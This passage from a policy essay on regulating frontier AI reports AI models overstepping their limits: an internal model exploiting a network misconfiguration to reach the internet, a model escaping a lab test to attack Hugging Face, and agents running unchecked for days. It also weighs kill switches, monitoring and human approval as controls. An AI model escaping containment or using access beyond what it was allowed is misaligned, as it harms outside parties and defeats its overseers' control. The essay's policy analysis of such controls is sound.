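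AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking them. That was a reasonable choice when the risks were mostly hypothetical, but Ziosi and colleagues say they no longer are. None of the three laws contains SB 1047's most controversial requirement, that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

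### Before a model goes on sale

In Illinois, a developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it deploys the model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its staff may have used the model for months by then. Toh argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Brennan Center, 2026). The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

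The Illinois law partly does this. It requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of the risks of internal use, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. These summaries might reveal that a company had no plan for containing its agents, but they would arrive far too late to stop a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which unfolded within days.

OpenAI had another failure two months after that break-in, when an internal model exploited a network configuration mistake and gained limited internet access, Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it strengthened its safeguards. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security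 incident*.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this takes at most 35 seconds once someone decides to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops, much as the safety controllers at the Saudi plant shut the process down when they detected a fault.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a company with so many computers, but an agent deleting 466 files a second, as Claude Code allegedly did, would delete another 16,000 in that time. Noticing the problem usually takes longer. The agents in the July test carried on for days, so cutting the final step from a minute to 35 seconds would have made almost no difference without better monitoring. The switch also can't stop a copy of a model on somebody else's computer.

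OpenAI adopted all these controls voluntarily, and a competitor can do without them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks security requirements for training are the least controversial of the current proposals. He also likes the idea of testing internal models before a laboratory uses them to develop their successors, but asks who would set the standard, since a company's judgement of its own model is probably not enough.

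Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule, under which laboratories could use only models they have already released for internal research. The public would then know what the laboratories were using. But a laboratory that needed a dangerous model for its research would have a reason to release it. Lorica doubts a related proposal for a trial period of public use, because the public has no access to a laboratory's training systems and so wouldn't discover what a model might do with them.

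California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lorica points out that when AI causes harm, it can be hard to separate faults in the model from mistakes by the company that deployed it. That difficulty hardly arises here because OpenAI both developed and deployed the model.

A lawsuit can cover conduct that no legislature thought to regulate, and the risk of being sued gives every developer a reason to be careful. But usually no one can sue until someone has been harmed. If a model gets out of its test environment and nobody outside is hurt, as could easily happen, there may be no one with a claim, even though the next model might do serious damage by the same route.

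### Is a laboratory's network an actuation point?

A laboratory's connection to the internet fits the definition of an actuation point because a model's output becomes a request there that can change someone else's computer. A good gate there, as elsewhere, has to cover every route out, and in September one route evidently wasn't covered. It also needs a rule that is easy to check. A ban on any live connection during training meets that condition, whereas a ban on harmful connections would require someone to judge each request.

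A law would still have to specify which laboratories it covered. A threshold based on research spending, like the one in the Carnegie proposal, would be easier to apply than one based on a model's skill at cyberattacks, because officials would have to test for that skill first. The law would then regulate a gate, but it would rely on an entity-based rule to decide which laboratories needed one.

Other levers inside a laboratory are harder to guard. If an agent can edit the code that trains the company's next model, a gate could limit how many chips the agent uses or require a person to approve each change. But the gate couldn't detect whether a change would make the next model more likely to deceive its users, and the person approving it might not be able to tell either. Someone would have to test the next model, which a model-based rule would require.

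### The water inspectors

Rules for the points where software controls physical or institutional systems need inspectors with the power to enforce them. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems' controls during sanitary surveys. These are the regular inspections of wells, tanks and treatment equipment that federal rules already required. The agency issued this instruction in a memorandum that reinterpreted existing regulations, rather than in a new regulation.

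Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and imposed a new duty without the public consultation the law requires. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Federal agencies said the attackers had probably exploited a default password on an internet-connected device. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. An inspector might not have reached Aliquippa in time, but a default password is one of the easiest faults to find.

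The EPA relied instead on an older requirement that water systems serving more than 3,300 people assess their risks and write an emergency plan. In May 2024 it announced that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had recently inspected didn't fully comply. The requirement doesn't cover roughly four in five community water systems because they are too small.

A shortage of inspectors is only part of the explanation. If one inspector could check 100 systems a year, visiting all 50,000 every three years would take about 167 people. That is more than the 125 who worked at the EU's AI Office in late 2025, but not many for a country the size of the United States. The EPA also lacked clear legal authority, and even if Congress provided it, many small towns would still lack the money to fix what an inspector finds.

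The memorandum illustrates what Ramzanali and Lenhart call regulatory debt, the habit of stretching laws written for other purposes. Their own examples come from rules on models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Officials can act quickly under an old law, but a rule that may be lifted within a month is hard to plan around.

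Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They doubt that an industry body modelled on FINRA would be enough, because FINRA enforces federal securities laws under the SEC's supervision. The waterworks industry has proposed its own body to write cybersecurity standards, which would likewise need an EPA with firm powers behind it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. The EPA's experience suggests that industries can't manage these risks alone either.

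### Five cases

The table below compares rules at the lever, on the model and on the developer in five cases, assuming that people obey the rules. In the first, a fault in a plant's ordinary software requests far too much chlorine. In the second, a thief uses a company's payment agent to send himself money. In the third, a model escapes from a laboratory test and attacks another company's servers. In the fourth, a model persuades an operator to raise the chlorine dose. In the fifth, someone downloads a published model, removes its safeguards and uses it against a water plant.

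| Case | Rule at the lever | Rule on the model | Rule on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty controller | Prevents the overdose, because the dose limit applies to any software | Misses it, because ordinary plant software is not a regulated model | Misses it, because the supplier is not a frontier developer |
| Misused agent | Prevents payments above the cap, but misses smaller ones | Prevents some obvious fraud if the model must refuse it, but misses requests that look normal | Detects patterns across customers if the developer must monitor them |
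| Break-in from a laboratory | Misses it unless the law covers the laboratory's connection or the victim's servers | Detects the ability in tests, but doesn't contain the model | Prevents many escapes through isolation, and detects others through monitoring |
| Persuaded operator | Prevents a dose above the limit, but misses a harmful dose within it | Detects persuasive ability in tests, but not the conversation that matters | Mostly misses it, because one conversation looks like ordinary advice |
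| Openly released model | Prevents the overdose if the attacker can't alter the gate | Prevents it only if the rule stops publication | Detects the danger if the developer must assess it before release, but misses later use |

Current laws do less than the table allows. American laws on developers address catastrophic risk, so they don't require anyone to look for a thief who steals $5,000. Most water systems aren't legally required to keep the dose limit that protects them in three of the five cases.

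The choice between a rule on models and a rule on developers matters least in the last case, because neither can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Both can delay its publication, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this may gain only about three months. That is one-sixtieth of the cycle for a plant that replaces its controllers every fifteen years, though the plant's operator could change every default password in that time if told to do so.
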